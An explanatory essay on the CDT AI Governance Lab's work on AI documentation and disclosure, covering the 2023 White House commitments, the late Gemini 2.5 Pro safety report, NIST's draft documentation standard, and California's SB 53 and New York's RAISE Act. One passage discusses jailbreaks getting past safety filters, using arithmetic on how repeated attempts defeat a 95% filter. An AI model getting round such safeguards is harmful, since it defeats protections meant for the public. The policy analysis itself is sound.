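# The CDT AI Governance Lab on what AI companies should document, disclose and open to outside checks

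## The lab and the promises AI companies made in 2023

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) is a nonprofit in Washington, D.C., that works on civil rights and civil liberties in digital technology. Its AI Governance Lab, announced on 23 October 2023, works on how companies should build, test and account for AI systems. CDT said in a newsletter that week, *AI Regulation Heats Up* (2023), that the lab would work directly with AI companies, support public-interest advocates and advise policymakers on standards and best practices. Its funders include the Ford Foundation, the Open Society Foundations and the Siegel Family Endowment, according to Biometric Update's *New public policy group forms to address AI risks*.

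Miranda Bogen is the Lab's founding director. Kevin Bankston, a former executive at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, joined as senior adviser. Both had worked at Meta, one of the companies whose promises this section examines. Bogen said at the time that she wanted the debate on AI regulation to move from high concepts to practical detail, according to IAPP's *How the leaders of CDT's new AI lab want to shape the policy conversation*. Amy Winecoff, also of CDT, wrote a 2024 report with Bogen on how companies document their AI systems. Gabriel Nicholas, another CDT author, wrote on giving researchers access to usage data, meaning information on how people use AI products. Some of the key documents are published in the name of CDT as a whole and list Bogen only as the contact, and the positions in them are CDT's.

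The lab mostly asks AI developers to record what they do and publish part of the record, so that people outside the company can use it to hold them to account. Suppose a developer tests whether its new model can help a novice make a dangerous pathogen. Writing down how the test worked and what it found is documentation, even if nobody outside the company sees it. Transparency begins when the company publishes the result. A researcher can then try to repeat the test, a business can decide whether to build on the model, and a regulator can ask why the company thought the result good enough for release. Publication may also change what companies do beforehand. CDT argues that a developer will be slower to skip a safety test if it must publicly admit skipping it.

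A company can keep excellent records and publish none of them, or it can publish something with too little detail for outsiders to use, which CDT and others call "transparency-washing". When the lab began, the obvious problem was publication. In the summer of 2023, CDT's president, Alexandra Reeve Givens, spoke of an "extraordinary information asymmetry" between technology companies and everyone else, in remarks that CDT reprinted in *The Summer of AI* (2023).

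### The eight promises

On 21 July 2023 President Biden brought seven companies to the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* announced the deal, and the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) gave the full text. The companies promised to:

1. test models by red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its failures, using both their own staff and outside experts;
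2. share information with governments and each other about risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards;
3. protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from hackers and from insiders;
4. reward outsiders who find and report flaws;
5. develop watermarks or similar tools so that users can tell when audio or images come from an AI system;
6. report publicly on what their models can do, where they fall short, and which uses are appropriate or inappropriate;
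7. give priority to research on societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy;
8. build advanced systems that help with large social problems, for example climate change and early cancer detection.

The sixth promise connects records to accountability by committing companies to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". Each report was to cover the safety evaluations the company had run (including tests for dangerous capabilities, as far as it could responsibly disclose them), serious limitations, effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing. Such a report is usually a model card or system card, which describes the purpose, testing, limits and risks of a model or a whole system.

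The July text counts generative models as "within scope" only if they are "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". Its example is models stronger than any then released, and it names GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 among the released models to beat. If "current" means July 2023, almost every flagship model since then is in scope. If it means the time of each model's release, only a model that beats every rival on that day is in scope, and the promise doesn't require companies to report on any others.

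Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) changed the promises to cover models stronger than the signing company's own best. That version covers a new top model from a company that trails its competitors, but not a release that is weaker than a model the same company already has. Neither version sets a deadline for the report. The preamble to the July text comes closest, because it lists making test results public among the things a company must do to ensure that products are safe "before introducing them to the public".

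The promises were not law, and the White House called them "only a first step" towards binding obligations. The companies said they meant to keep the promises until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

### Why CDT thinks voluntary promises are unstable

In April 2025 CDT commented on a draft report by the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which was advising the state on how to govern advanced AI. CDT wrote that most of the industry's existing transparency came from voluntary promises, which were "not a stable foundation" for managing risk. One reason was that companies use different technical methods to assess the same risk, so researchers and policymakers cannot compare results across companies. The other was that a company's willingness to keep a promise can change when its business incentives change.

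These reasons are not equally strong. Incompatible methods are a real problem, but not one specific to voluntary commitments. A statute that required a safety report without specifying a method would have the same problem, and companies could agree on a common method without a statute. The incentive problem, however, arises because the promises are voluntary. CDT explains in a footnote that a more capable model may earn more, so any delay to prepare a disclosure costs more, and that such a model may also have hazardous abilities its maker would prefer not to advertise. If that is right, companies are most tempted to skip the report for the models about which outsiders most need one.

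CDT's example was Google, which released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card, while presenting it as the leader on common benchmarks. *Google breaks its promises*, the Transformer newsletter article that CDT cites, argued that the 2023 promises covered the model because Google's own publicity called it state of the art on a wide range of benchmarks, which would put it beyond the industry frontier. That seems correct on either reading of "current".

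*Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) reports that Google had by then made much the same promise three times, first at the White House, then under a code of conduct that the G7 countries adopted in October 2023, and again at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The Seoul version let companies withhold information if releasing it would increase risk, or would expose commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. It also asked companies to explain what part governments and other outsiders played in their risk assessments. Google did not answer when the reporters asked whether the British or American government institutes had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro. A spokesperson said the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming".

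A six-page model card followed in mid-April, three weeks after the release. Bankston called it "meager" and saw in it "a race to the bottom on AI safety and transparency" (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). The card lacked key results, such as details of red-teaming for help with biological weapons. Bankston suggested that Google might not have finished its safety tests when it released the model, or that it might have finished them and adopted a policy of withholding results until every user had access. The first would be a much more serious failure than the second, but the documents did not show which was true.

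Google called any suggestion that it had broken its promise "inaccurate". It said the model was a "preview" and that a fuller technical report would come with the final version. That report, Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025), is dated 17 June, nearly three months after the first release. The wording of the 2023 text partly supports Google, because it sets no deadline and does not specify whether a preview counts as a public release. But people outside the company were already using the model, and for three weeks they had no safety report at all. Outsiders can do little to enforce a promise that a company can keep this way. The dispute continued into the summer, when British lawmakers accused Google of breaking its Seoul pledge in a letter covered by Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025).

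The pattern extends beyond Google. OpenAI released its Deep Research tool weeks before the system card for it, and critics found Meta's report on Llama 4 short and thin. OpenAI also declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model", since the company's own reasoning models beat it on many benchmarks. The loose wording of the 2023 promises matters here. OpenAI advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, so the promises very probably covered it unless their threshold had moved up from GPT-4. The same week, OpenAI revised its internal rules to say that it would consider releasing a model with a "critical" risk if a competitor had already released a similar one. This is very close to what CDT fears from competition, though some experts praised OpenAI for saying openly how it would decide.

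However, OpenAI did publish a safety report for its new reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, that week. CDT can point to several promises that large companies broke or bent under commercial pressure in the spring of 2025, but these cases do not establish that companies become steadily less likely to keep their promises as their models gain in value. Bankston still told Nolan and Kahn that lawmakers would have to "develop and enforce clear transparency requirements that the companies can’t shirk".

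### Scoring sixteen companies

Wang, Huang and colleagues ran a broader test in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (October 2025). They scored all sixteen signatories: the seven from July 2023, the eight from September, and Apple, which signed in July 2024. They broke the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from their wording. The sixth promise, for instance, became seven indicators, among them whether the company reports capabilities, limitations and safety evaluations. For each of the 480 pairs of company and indicator, two authors independently looked for proof in material the company had published by 31 December 2024. They agreed on 75.6% of the pairs, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

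The companies scored 53.3% on average (54% in the paper's abstract). OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80.0% and Google with 76.7%; Apple came last with 13.3%. Companies did worst on the promise about model weights, where eleven of the sixteen scored zero. The average for that promise is 17% in the abstract but 22.9% in the results section. The lower figure fits the paper's details. The three best companies each met two of the three indicators, and the other two that scored above zero can have met only one each, which gives an average of 16.7% across all sixteen.

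Some of the high marks mean less than they appear to. Watermarking averaged 92.2%, but half of the companies make no audio or image models and so passed automatically. The other half still averaged 83.9%. Every company received the point for reporting what its models can do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces, since capabilities attract customers. OpenAI, which scored highest overall, missed the points for reporting limitations and appropriate uses. This fits CDT's argument about incentives, since companies most readily disclose what is profitable to disclose.

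The paper acknowledges a limit of its method. Only the sixth promise required publication, so a company could guard its weights very well, disclose nothing for good security reasons, and score zero. The 17% score therefore measures how much outsiders can confirm about weight security, and is weak evidence of how secure the weights are. Scores can also be too high. Meta received the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety organisations, even though end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

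It is also difficult to use the study to support CDT's claim of instability, because instability is change over time and the study is a snapshot that stops three months before Gemini 2.5 Pro came out. The study shows that compliance was uneven and hard for outsiders to verify. Google, however, ranked third of sixteen at the end of 2024 and still lapsed afterward.

### What the promises achieved

In ITIF's *Starting with private sector commitments will help the US strike the right balance* (2023), Daniel Castro and Hodan Omaar argued for voluntary promises because governments and companies can make and refine them much faster than laws. A year later, several people interviewed for Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* said the promises had been a good first step, partly because they let policymakers see early versions of possible rules in practice.

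There is also some evidence that companies changed their practices. In 2024, *MIT Technology Review* asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues' summary of the answers, companies had taken steps on red-teaming and watermarking and had invested in safety research, but had made less progress on information sharing, rewards for outside reports, and public reporting. In an account of its progress on voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) described working with outside red-teamers on voice and video generation and inviting safety researchers to apply for early access to its next frontier model.

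Companies have made the clearest gains on work they can do privately and then describe in their own words. Grant Fergusson of EPIC, a digital-policy advocacy group, complained to Transformer that even where companies said they had red-teamed thoroughly, outsiders didn't know the results or exactly what the testers had looked for. Google, Microsoft and Meta also ran bounty programmes that rewarded outside reports. According to the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, these technically met the promise but excluded jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards.

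It is harder to tell whether the promises caused any of this. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69.0% in the scoring study and the September group 44.6%. The first group had two more months to publish, but both had over fifteen months before the cut-off, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the promises better. If they are right, the White House was partly writing down what the leading companies already did. To make the effect of future promises easier to judge, they suggest that each company publish a report six months after signing on what it has done under each promise, making clear what it would not have done otherwise. The 2023 promises did not include such a report.

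## How documentation inside a company is meant to work

A company can publish only what its staff have written down. The lab's main study of those internal records, *Improving Governance Outcomes Through AI Documentation* (Winecoff and Bogen, September 2024), reviews 37 proposed frameworks for documenting AI and 21 studies with evidence on how documentation works in practice. A framework is usually a form or a set of questions, such as a template for a model card. An academic version with the same title (2024) became a paper at CHI 2025, a conference on human-computer interaction, and covers 22 studies instead of 21.

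Only eight of the 37 frameworks offered empirical evidence, according to Winecoff and Bogen, and their list of sources shows just seven that researchers had tried out with practitioners, the people who build AI or work with it. For another 26, the evidence was a completed example, which the framework's inventors had usually filled in. An engineer with a deadline may do much worse with a form than the people who designed it, who know what every question means and want it to succeed.

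### What staff can record

For a dataset, staff can record what each entry represents, where the data came from, who labelled it and how they cleaned it. They can also note whether it contains personal information and whether the licence allows their intended use.

Developers can record a model's version, its architecture, how they trained it, its intended uses and the uses they advise against. They should also describe how they tested it, because a score means little without the method. Winecoff and Bogen give the example of a music recommender whose developers measure how well it matches listeners' existing tastes. A high score would be of little use to a team that wants to help listeners discover new genres.

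Most products combine a model with other components, which may include safety filters, software from other companies and a user interface. A component can behave differently once it is connected to the others. System documentation covers the whole system, often with a diagram of how the parts interact.

Finally, staff can record procedures, such as how people labelled the data, which legal or ethical reviews took place, and what the company did to reduce a risk. Nobody can work these out later by examining the finished model. The reason a team rejected a data source, for example, may exist only in the team's memory. Practitioners often forget such details, and reconstructing them is slow and error-prone, so Winecoff and Bogen advise recording them during the work.

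### Four ways records could improve decisions

The simplest theory is that records give people the information they need to use a system responsibly. If a team learns that a dataset contains material collected without consent, it can avoid training a model that its lawyers will later block. This works only if the record is complete and correct, and public records often aren't. The review cites a study by Liang and colleagues (2024), who found evaluation results in fewer than 30% of model cards. Pepe and colleagues (2024) found cards with the wrong licence information, which could lead a business to break a licence unknowingly.

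Many public models have no card. *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation* (Bajcsy and Keyrouz, 2026) found that in December 2025, about a third of the models on Hugging Face, the largest open repository of AI models, had no README file (753,881 of 2,305,649). The site keeps a model's documentation in that file. But most models on the site get little use, so the count is weak evidence of how large developers document their main products. When Bajcsy and Keyrouz ranked the models by downloads and took every 100,000th, only one of the documented models in the sample had more than 102 downloads.

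Bajcsy and Keyrouz also tested whether people download well-documented models more. They ranked cards by how many words each shared with a draft US government template and compared this with the ranking by downloads. The correlation was 0.31 in a sample of 16 cards, 0.33 in a sample of 92, and about zero among the most popular models. Of the 28 template words they report as missing from all 1.6 million cards, 25 contain the letter b, among them "number" and "available", so their software probably dropped such words. The correlations deserve little weight, both because of this probable error and because shared words are a weak measure of quality.

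Another theory is that records help teams work together. Engineers, designers and lawyers each see part of a product, and a shared document gives them a common starting point. Records seem to help most here by starting conversations. In the studies that Winecoff and Bogen reviewed, many practitioners skimmed the documentation and then asked for a meeting, and designers often preferred to talk to data scientists directly. In one project, documenting a dataset led teams to discuss what gender means and decide together how to label it.

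A business that builds on another company's general-purpose model usually can't question the engineers who made it, and those engineers can't foresee every use. Technical language also makes documentation harder to understand. In one study, a significant share of non-technical readers could not correctly identify a model's basic purpose from its documentation.

Records might also prompt people to think about ethics. Boyd (2021) gave 23 practitioners a scenario and a dataset, and gave some of them documentation for the dataset. Those with the documentation more often noticed ethical problems unprompted. The others often recognised the problems when Boyd pressed them, and both groups struggled to plan a response. The study is too small to measure the size of the effect, but it suggests that documentation reminds people to consider ethical problems without showing them how to solve them.

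Shen and colleagues (2022) had more encouraging results with Wikipedia communities, where writing documentation as a group led to better-informed decisions about system design. But Wikipedia's editors are used to debating rules together, and a product team with a launch date may not be. In a business setting, an ethnographic study by Miceli and colleagues (2021) found that although practitioners recognised that identity is complex, their organisation still sorted race into mutually exclusive categories, because business demands largely determined how it documented data.

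The broadest theory is that documentation spreads good practice. Engineers who must justify a choice may choose more carefully, a record of failed approaches can save colleagues from repeating them, and auditors need records to check a company's claims. Winecoff and Bogen write that the evidence "largely supports" such wider benefits. That seems too generous, since much of their support comes from practitioners' opinions and framework authors' hypotheses, and they acknowledge that direct evidence of better governance is limited. Documentation can also spread mistakes. If one team records the wrong limits for a dataset, every team that reuses it may inherit the error.

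### Why staff may leave risks out

Companies rarely reward good documentation unless a regulator or client demands it. Engineers told researchers that documentation counts for less in performance evaluations and promotions than product work, and the people who write a record are often not the ones who benefit from it. Under time pressure, some leave questions blank or paste in text about a different system.

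Risks are especially easy to omit. Some practitioners feel unqualified to speculate about how other people will use their model. Others fear that readers will take a list of known risks as a sign that the company has dealt with every risk. A note showing that a team foresaw a harm and released the product anyway could also help someone who sues the company.

There is little evidence for the legal worry. The 2024 report bases it on a workshop CDT held that June, and in the CHI version Winecoff and Bogen say only that practitioners "could plausibly" have this concern. If the worry is common, however, it complicates CDT's argument that having to publish makes developers less willing to skip safety tests, because the prospect of outside readers also gives staff a reason to describe their tests vaguely or to discuss the worst findings in a meeting without writing them down.

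The lab advises companies to reward good records, have someone review them, and ask about concrete properties, such as personal information in a dataset, before speculative harms. This should make the forms easier to complete honestly. It doesn't remove the legal problem, because a concrete fact can be just as damaging in court as speculation about harm.

### Five choices about the form of the records

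A company first has to choose between standard and custom documentation forms. Standard forms make models easier to find and compare, and they show writers what readers expect. Custom forms can cover risks that a general form misses. For instance, the origin of medical data matters a great deal because hospitals serve different patients, while the origin of code may matter much less. Winecoff and Bogen recommend standard forms by default, with sections that teams can adapt when they have a reason to.

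Data scientists, lawyers and users need different information, which is an argument for writing several documents. But someone has to maintain them all, and readers may not know which one to trust. The lab advises companies to identify the most important readers and to be realistic about what staff can produce. When time is short, maintaining one accurate, up-to-date document is better than writing several and neglecting them.

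Interactive documents let readers open the details they need or try the model themselves. Several studies found that this helped people without technical training. But building them takes engineering work, and a badly organised interface can overwhelm its users. The lab suggests interactive tools mainly for general-purpose models, alongside a static document that gives everyone the same information.

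How long documentation should be depends partly on how much staff time a company has. In early case studies of Bender and Friedman's framework for documenting language data, completing the record for a dataset took two to three hours, excluding the time needed to gather the information. At that rate, one person would need 1,000 to 1,500 hours, or roughly 25 to 37 full working weeks, to document 500 datasets. A large AI developer could easily spare that time, but a small start-up might not be able to. The estimate is only a rough guide because the framework dates from 2018 and was designed for language data, and gathering the information could take longer than writing it up.

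Long documents also tire readers. A participant in one study said of hunting for information, "I would lose patience after 30-40 seconds." Short documents can leave out something vital. For example, a team predicting patients' health over time needs to know how a hospital recorded its timestamps, even if most other users don't. The lab recommends starting with the core facts and asking readers what is missing. It prefers a short, reliable record to a long one full of errors.

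Finally, companies have to decide how much to automate. Software can extract a dataset's size or a model's parameters, but people have to explain why they chose the data or accepted a risk. Winecoff and Bogen recommend dividing the work this way and checking the automated part carefully, since an error there can recur with every update. In the CHI version, they caution that the parts people write are the most likely to go out of date and often the most important for managing risk.

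The report presents this advice as recommendations, but the CHI version turns many of the same points into questions for future research. Treating them as questions fits the evidence better, because Winecoff and Bogen acknowledge that they did not directly study any framework in use.

### Agents and frequent updates

The empirical studies in the review date from 2019 to 2024, before attention shifted to agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks with some independence. Partnership on AI's *Shaping AI Transparency Processes with NIST* (2026) dates that shift to 2025. The findings about human behaviour probably still apply, because people forget why they made a decision whatever they are building, and frequent releases give them less time to write it down.

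The findings about what to record apply less well to agents. An agent's risks depend heavily on which tools it can use and what it may do without permission, so a description of the model alone omits much of what matters. General-purpose models already posed a version of this problem, which Winecoff and Bogen list among the questions researchers still have to answer. Frequent updates worsen the drawback of handwritten records, because an explanation of last month's safety decision may not apply to this month's model.

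AI might help with some of the checking. Bajcsy and Keyrouz suggest building an agent that follows the instructions in a model card, runs the model on test data and compares the results with what the card leads users to expect. This could catch missing steps and wrong technical details, but it could not recover why a company thought the model was safe enough to release.

### CDT and the NIST standard

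The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, is drafting a voluntary standard for documenting datasets and models. The standard covers public documents, but companies would have to compile them from their internal records. NIST's *Extended Outline* (September 2025) leaves out documentation of whole systems, on the grounds that researchers had studied it less and companies had less experience with it.

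CDT objected that many of the most significant risks come from how components interact, according to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*. CDT asked NIST to acknowledge the importance of system documentation and make it a focus of future work, a modest request since NIST had already called such documentation "a natural future extension". It also asked for advice on how often to update records, and questioned why the governance section was minimal when a company's decisions shape how its models behave.

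The lab's review gives NIST's position some support. Eight of the 37 frameworks that Winecoff and Bogen list are mainly about whole systems, and their table shows no practitioner study for any of the eight. All seven frameworks with such studies concern data or models. This lack of studies is a good reason to be cautious about fixing a detailed template for systems, but a weaker reason to offer no guidance, particularly now that companies are deploying agents.

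In July 2026, NIST released a fuller draft, Amironesei and Dunietz's *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (2026), and took comments until 16 September (ANSI, 2026). NIST plans to revise the draft and submit it to the private-sector committee that represents the United States in international AI standards work.

The draft still leaves system documentation to future work. It defines a model as the architecture and parameters alone, which excludes even a filter that screens the model's answers. Amironesei and Dunietz explain that NIST found no principled way to include some surrounding components and leave out others, and invite suggestions. Both templates have a separate governance field that companies should normally complete but don't have to. The draft advises companies to document continuously and keep records current, but sets no interval for updates.

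Some of the draft's advice addresses the problems the lab found. Amironesei and Dunietz recommend giving staff time and money for documentation and recognising the work in performance reviews. It is hard to tell how much CDT influenced this, because others were also pressing NIST. For example, the software industry group BSA (2025) asked for stronger protection of proprietary information, and the draft advises companies to leave such information out of public documents.

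The main templates require only a field that identifies the dataset or model. Evaluation results are optional, even though Winecoff and Bogen describe them as highly relevant to many of the people who rely on such documents. A model card with a name, a version number and no test results could therefore satisfy the main template. A default profile in an annex adds more detailed requirements, but companies can modify it or use another.

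## What developers should publish, and when

Almost every field in NIST's template is optional, so it doesn't specify what a company must tell the public. CDT addressed that question in its April 2025 comments to the California working group, which list Bogen as the contact. The group's draft report had recommended transparency about developers' safety practices and the tests they run before release. CDT agreed but thought the recommendations needed more detail.

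### The requests and the reasons for them

CDT wants developers to describe their technical safeguards and how they judge whether those safeguards work. It gives the example of jailbreak research, where researchers compete to build defences that score well on standard tests, but outsiders can't tell from a score whether a defence is good enough for a particular model. Suppose a filter stops 95% of attempts. An attacker who tries fifty independent tricks has about a 92% chance of getting through at least once. That may be fine for a homework tutor, but it may be too much risk for a model that could help someone make a pathogen.

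Developers should also explain how they decide that a risk is low enough to release a model. Two companies could get identical test results and make opposite decisions, because each has to choose how much risk to accept. If a company publishes its reasoning, outsiders can challenge that choice as well as the measurements. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a similar commitment from OpenAI to publish "our reasoning for the deployment decision" for major releases, though OpenAI may redact or summarise some of what it discloses.

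Companies are less forthcoming when asked to commit in advance. 張 (2026), in *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查*, reports on a New York City Council hearing that October. Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could not clearly say how great the risk of catastrophe was, or promise to automatically hold back any model that had not passed independent safety tests.

CDT also asks how a developer will respond if a serious risk appears. It says little about why this matters, but tests miss some risks, and a business that has built a product on someone else's model needs to know whether the developer would fix, restrict or withdraw it.

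CDT's most demanding request is that companies publish test results in enough scientific detail for independent experts to analyse, criticise and replicate the tests. Companies sometimes reduce their results to a rating such as "low" or "medium" risk. If a company rates its model "medium" for help with biological weapons, a reader can't tell whether the testers were biologists, whether they had switched off the safeguards, or how much better they did with the model than with a search engine. Another company's "medium" may also mean something different.

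CDT wants this even from companies that act in good faith, because testing is a young science and honest testers make mistakes. It notes that when the research group Epoch AI ran OpenAI's o3-mini on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, its results differed substantially from OpenAI's own. A test can also be run correctly but measure the wrong thing. CDT cites an argument by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that GPT-4's scores on professional exams were poor evidence of how well it would do professional work.

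Finally, CDT asks the working group to consider having developers update their documentation at regular intervals as well as at major releases. Developers usually publish a system card when they launch a model, then change the model through frequent small updates. If each of ten updates raises a model's success rate on some dangerous task by two percentage points, no single update seems to deserve a new card, but the final success rate is 20 points higher than the card indicates. CDT doesn't propose a particular interval, but the choice matters because an annual report would miss most changes to a model that is updated every month.

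### Transparency-washing

CDT warns that vague demands for transparency invite transparency-washing, since companies can easily make token disclosures. It also believes a weak disclosure rule can use up lawmakers' limited time and political will before they get to a better one.

CDT wants every recommendation to be specific and to serve a stated regulatory objective. The objective determines what a company should publish. A hospital deciding whether to build on a model needs error rates on medical tasks. A regulator judging whether the model's release was reasonable needs the safety results and the threshold the company applied. A general duty to "describe limitations" might give neither of them this information. CDT also says rules should reward accurate disclosure and let others hold a company accountable for unacceptable behaviour.

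California's AB 2013, a law on disclosing training data, took effect in 2026, and the first responses show how little detail companies may give. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) examines these responses. OpenAI wrote that it uses publicly available data, data from partners, and information from users, trainers and researchers. Google posted a similarly brief statement covering all its generative AI services, from Ads to YouTube, though it acknowledged that it might train on copyrighted material and consumer information. A photographer who wanted to know whether either company had used her pictures would learn almost nothing from these statements.

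This is good evidence for CDT's condition. It also suggests that compulsion alone won't fix the problems with voluntary disclosure, because these companies were responding to a law. Companies could respond to CDT's own requests in the same way, for example by writing one paragraph about careful review by senior experts to explain how they decide that a risk is acceptable. CDT's comments set a usable standard for test results, which is whether an expert could replicate them, but no comparable standard for explaining a release decision.

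### Trade secrets, security, cost and free speech

CDT acknowledges that disclosure mandates raise concerns about trade secrets and security, but doesn't answer either at length. xAI raised the trade-secret concern when it objected to AB 2013, arguing that disclosure would provide a "roadmap" to how it develops and trains its models, according to *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*. The trade-secret concern is stronger for training data and methods than for safety test results, which needn't reveal how a company built the model.

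Security is harder to reconcile with CDT's requests, because publishing enough detail for outsiders to fully replicate a biological-weapons test may reveal information the developer is trying to keep from attackers. Publishing the questions can also spoil the test, since later models may train on them. A developer could publish the method and aggregate results, and give the sensitive material only to a regulator or vetted experts. CDT's comments don't work out such an arrangement.

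CDT says voluntary promises are unstable partly because delay is costly, but it never estimates what its own requests would cost. Anthropic wrote in response to the same draft report that transparency can be "low-cost, high-impact" when done thoughtfully. Its view is useful because it would have to comply. But Anthropic already published detailed system cards, so a new duty to publish would cost it less than it would cost a rival that publishes little.

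CDT itself raised the constitutional objection. American courts generally treat a law that makes someone convey a particular message as compelled speech and apply their strictest review, which few laws survive. They are more lenient with some disclosure rules, such as those requiring plain facts about a product. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that a California law probably violated the First Amendment by making large social media companies report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The court reasoned that this forced companies to take positions on contested subjects.

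CDT replies that the First Amendment is "not absolute", and that California should draft its rules to qualify for the more lenient review. This is sensible advice, but CDT doesn't say which of its requests would qualify. A test score looks like a fact about a product, while a company's account of why it considers a risk acceptable looks much more like an opinion. If courts agree, the requests about internal judgement, which add the most to the draft report, are also the easiest to challenge. California could respond that preventing mass deaths is a more important and far less disputed purpose than monitoring content moderation.

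### What companies disclosed before the new laws

CDT cited the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which academics score AI companies on 100 indicators, to show how little the public could see. CDT gave the average scores as 37 for October 2023 and 58 for May 2024. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the December 2025 edition covers 13 companies, with an average score of 41. The abstract of the accompanying paper, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), gives the average as 40. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14.

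The fall in the average score from 58 overstates the change because the team made several indicators stricter, added new ones, and scored four companies for the first time. Those four averaged 21.5, and without them the overall average would be about 50.

Rankings are a better guide, since every company is scored on the same indicators in a given year. Among the six companies that appear in all three editions of the Index, Meta and OpenAI took the top two places in 2023 and the bottom two in 2025, while AI21 and Anthropic rose from fourth and fifth to the top two. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* reports that Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 in a single year. Unlike the study of the White House promises, the Index follows companies over time. It supports CDT's claim that voluntary openness is unstable, but it doesn't show that openness only declines.

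Stanford HAI concludes that transparency depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it, not on industry-wide incentives. I expect incentives matter more than that suggests, because the Index also shows that companies selling to other businesses disclose considerably more than the rest, and business customers can ask for information before they buy.

### What the law now requires

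The working group published its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), on 17 June 2025. It is unclear how much CDT's comments shaped the report, since the draft already favoured disclosure of safety practices and testing. The final report set out principles to inform legislation, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025). It left the exact duties to lawmakers. State senator Scott Wiener's office then changed his bill, SB 53, to "more closely align" with the report, according to Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law. What to Know About SB53*.

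SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places the most duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The text, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires these large developers to publish a safety framework, comply with it, and publish a report on each new model no later than its release. The law counts a model as deployed once outsiders can use it, unless the main purpose of giving them access is development or evaluation. A company with a large enough model therefore probably could not call it a preview and publish the report later, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

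New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and, in March 2026, signed amendments that aligned it with California's law, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its disclosure section, New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements*, repeats most of California's wording but requires the framework to describe the company's practices "in detail".

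Under Articles 53 and 55 of the EU AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation for regulators and give information to businesses that build on their models. The main thing they must publish is a summary of their training content. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce their risks and report serious incidents.

| CDT's request | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
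|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards, and how the developer judges that they work | Public framework covers safeguards and reviews of their adequacy | Same, "in detail" | Duty to assess and reduce systemic risks; no general duty to publish the assessment |
| How it decides to release | Public framework covers risk thresholds and review before release; no duty to give reasons for each decision | Same, "in detail" | No general duty to publish reasons |
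| Response to serious risks | Public framework covers incident response; incident reports to the state within 15 days | Same, but reports within 72 hours | Serious incidents reported to regulators for systemic-risk models |
| Test results that experts can replicate | Public summaries only | Public summaries only | Results and testing process documented for regulators, on request |
| Regular updates | New report for a new or "substantially modified" model; yearly framework review | Same; regulator may add duties | Documentation kept up to date, but not published |

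The American laws fall furthest short on test results. A company can comply by publishing a summary, and according to the California State Assembly's analysis, SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". Companies can still use incompatible methods, which was one of CDT's complaints about voluntary promises. They may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but they must describe and justify each redaction as far as they safely can and keep the unredacted version for five years.

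A series of small updates might also still go unreported, because each developer explains in its own framework how it decides that a modification is substantial. The yearly review covers the framework and doesn't require new tests of the model. New York could improve on this, since its new AI office may consider further reporting or publication requirements under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (Public.Law).

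SB 53 is stronger where it makes a company comply with its own framework. If OpenAI's framework under the law includes its promise to publish the reasoning behind a release, California can enforce that promise even though the statute itself doesn't require this. OpenAI could still drop the promise under commercial pressure, but it would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days, which makes it harder to retreat quietly. The weakness is that making promises enforceable gives companies a reason to promise less in the first place.

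Both state laws also cover a narrower range of risks than CDT does. California's framework and risk summaries deal with catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of a single incident that contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. A developer can meet these requirements without reporting on bias or privacy, which the 2023 White House commitments at least mentioned.

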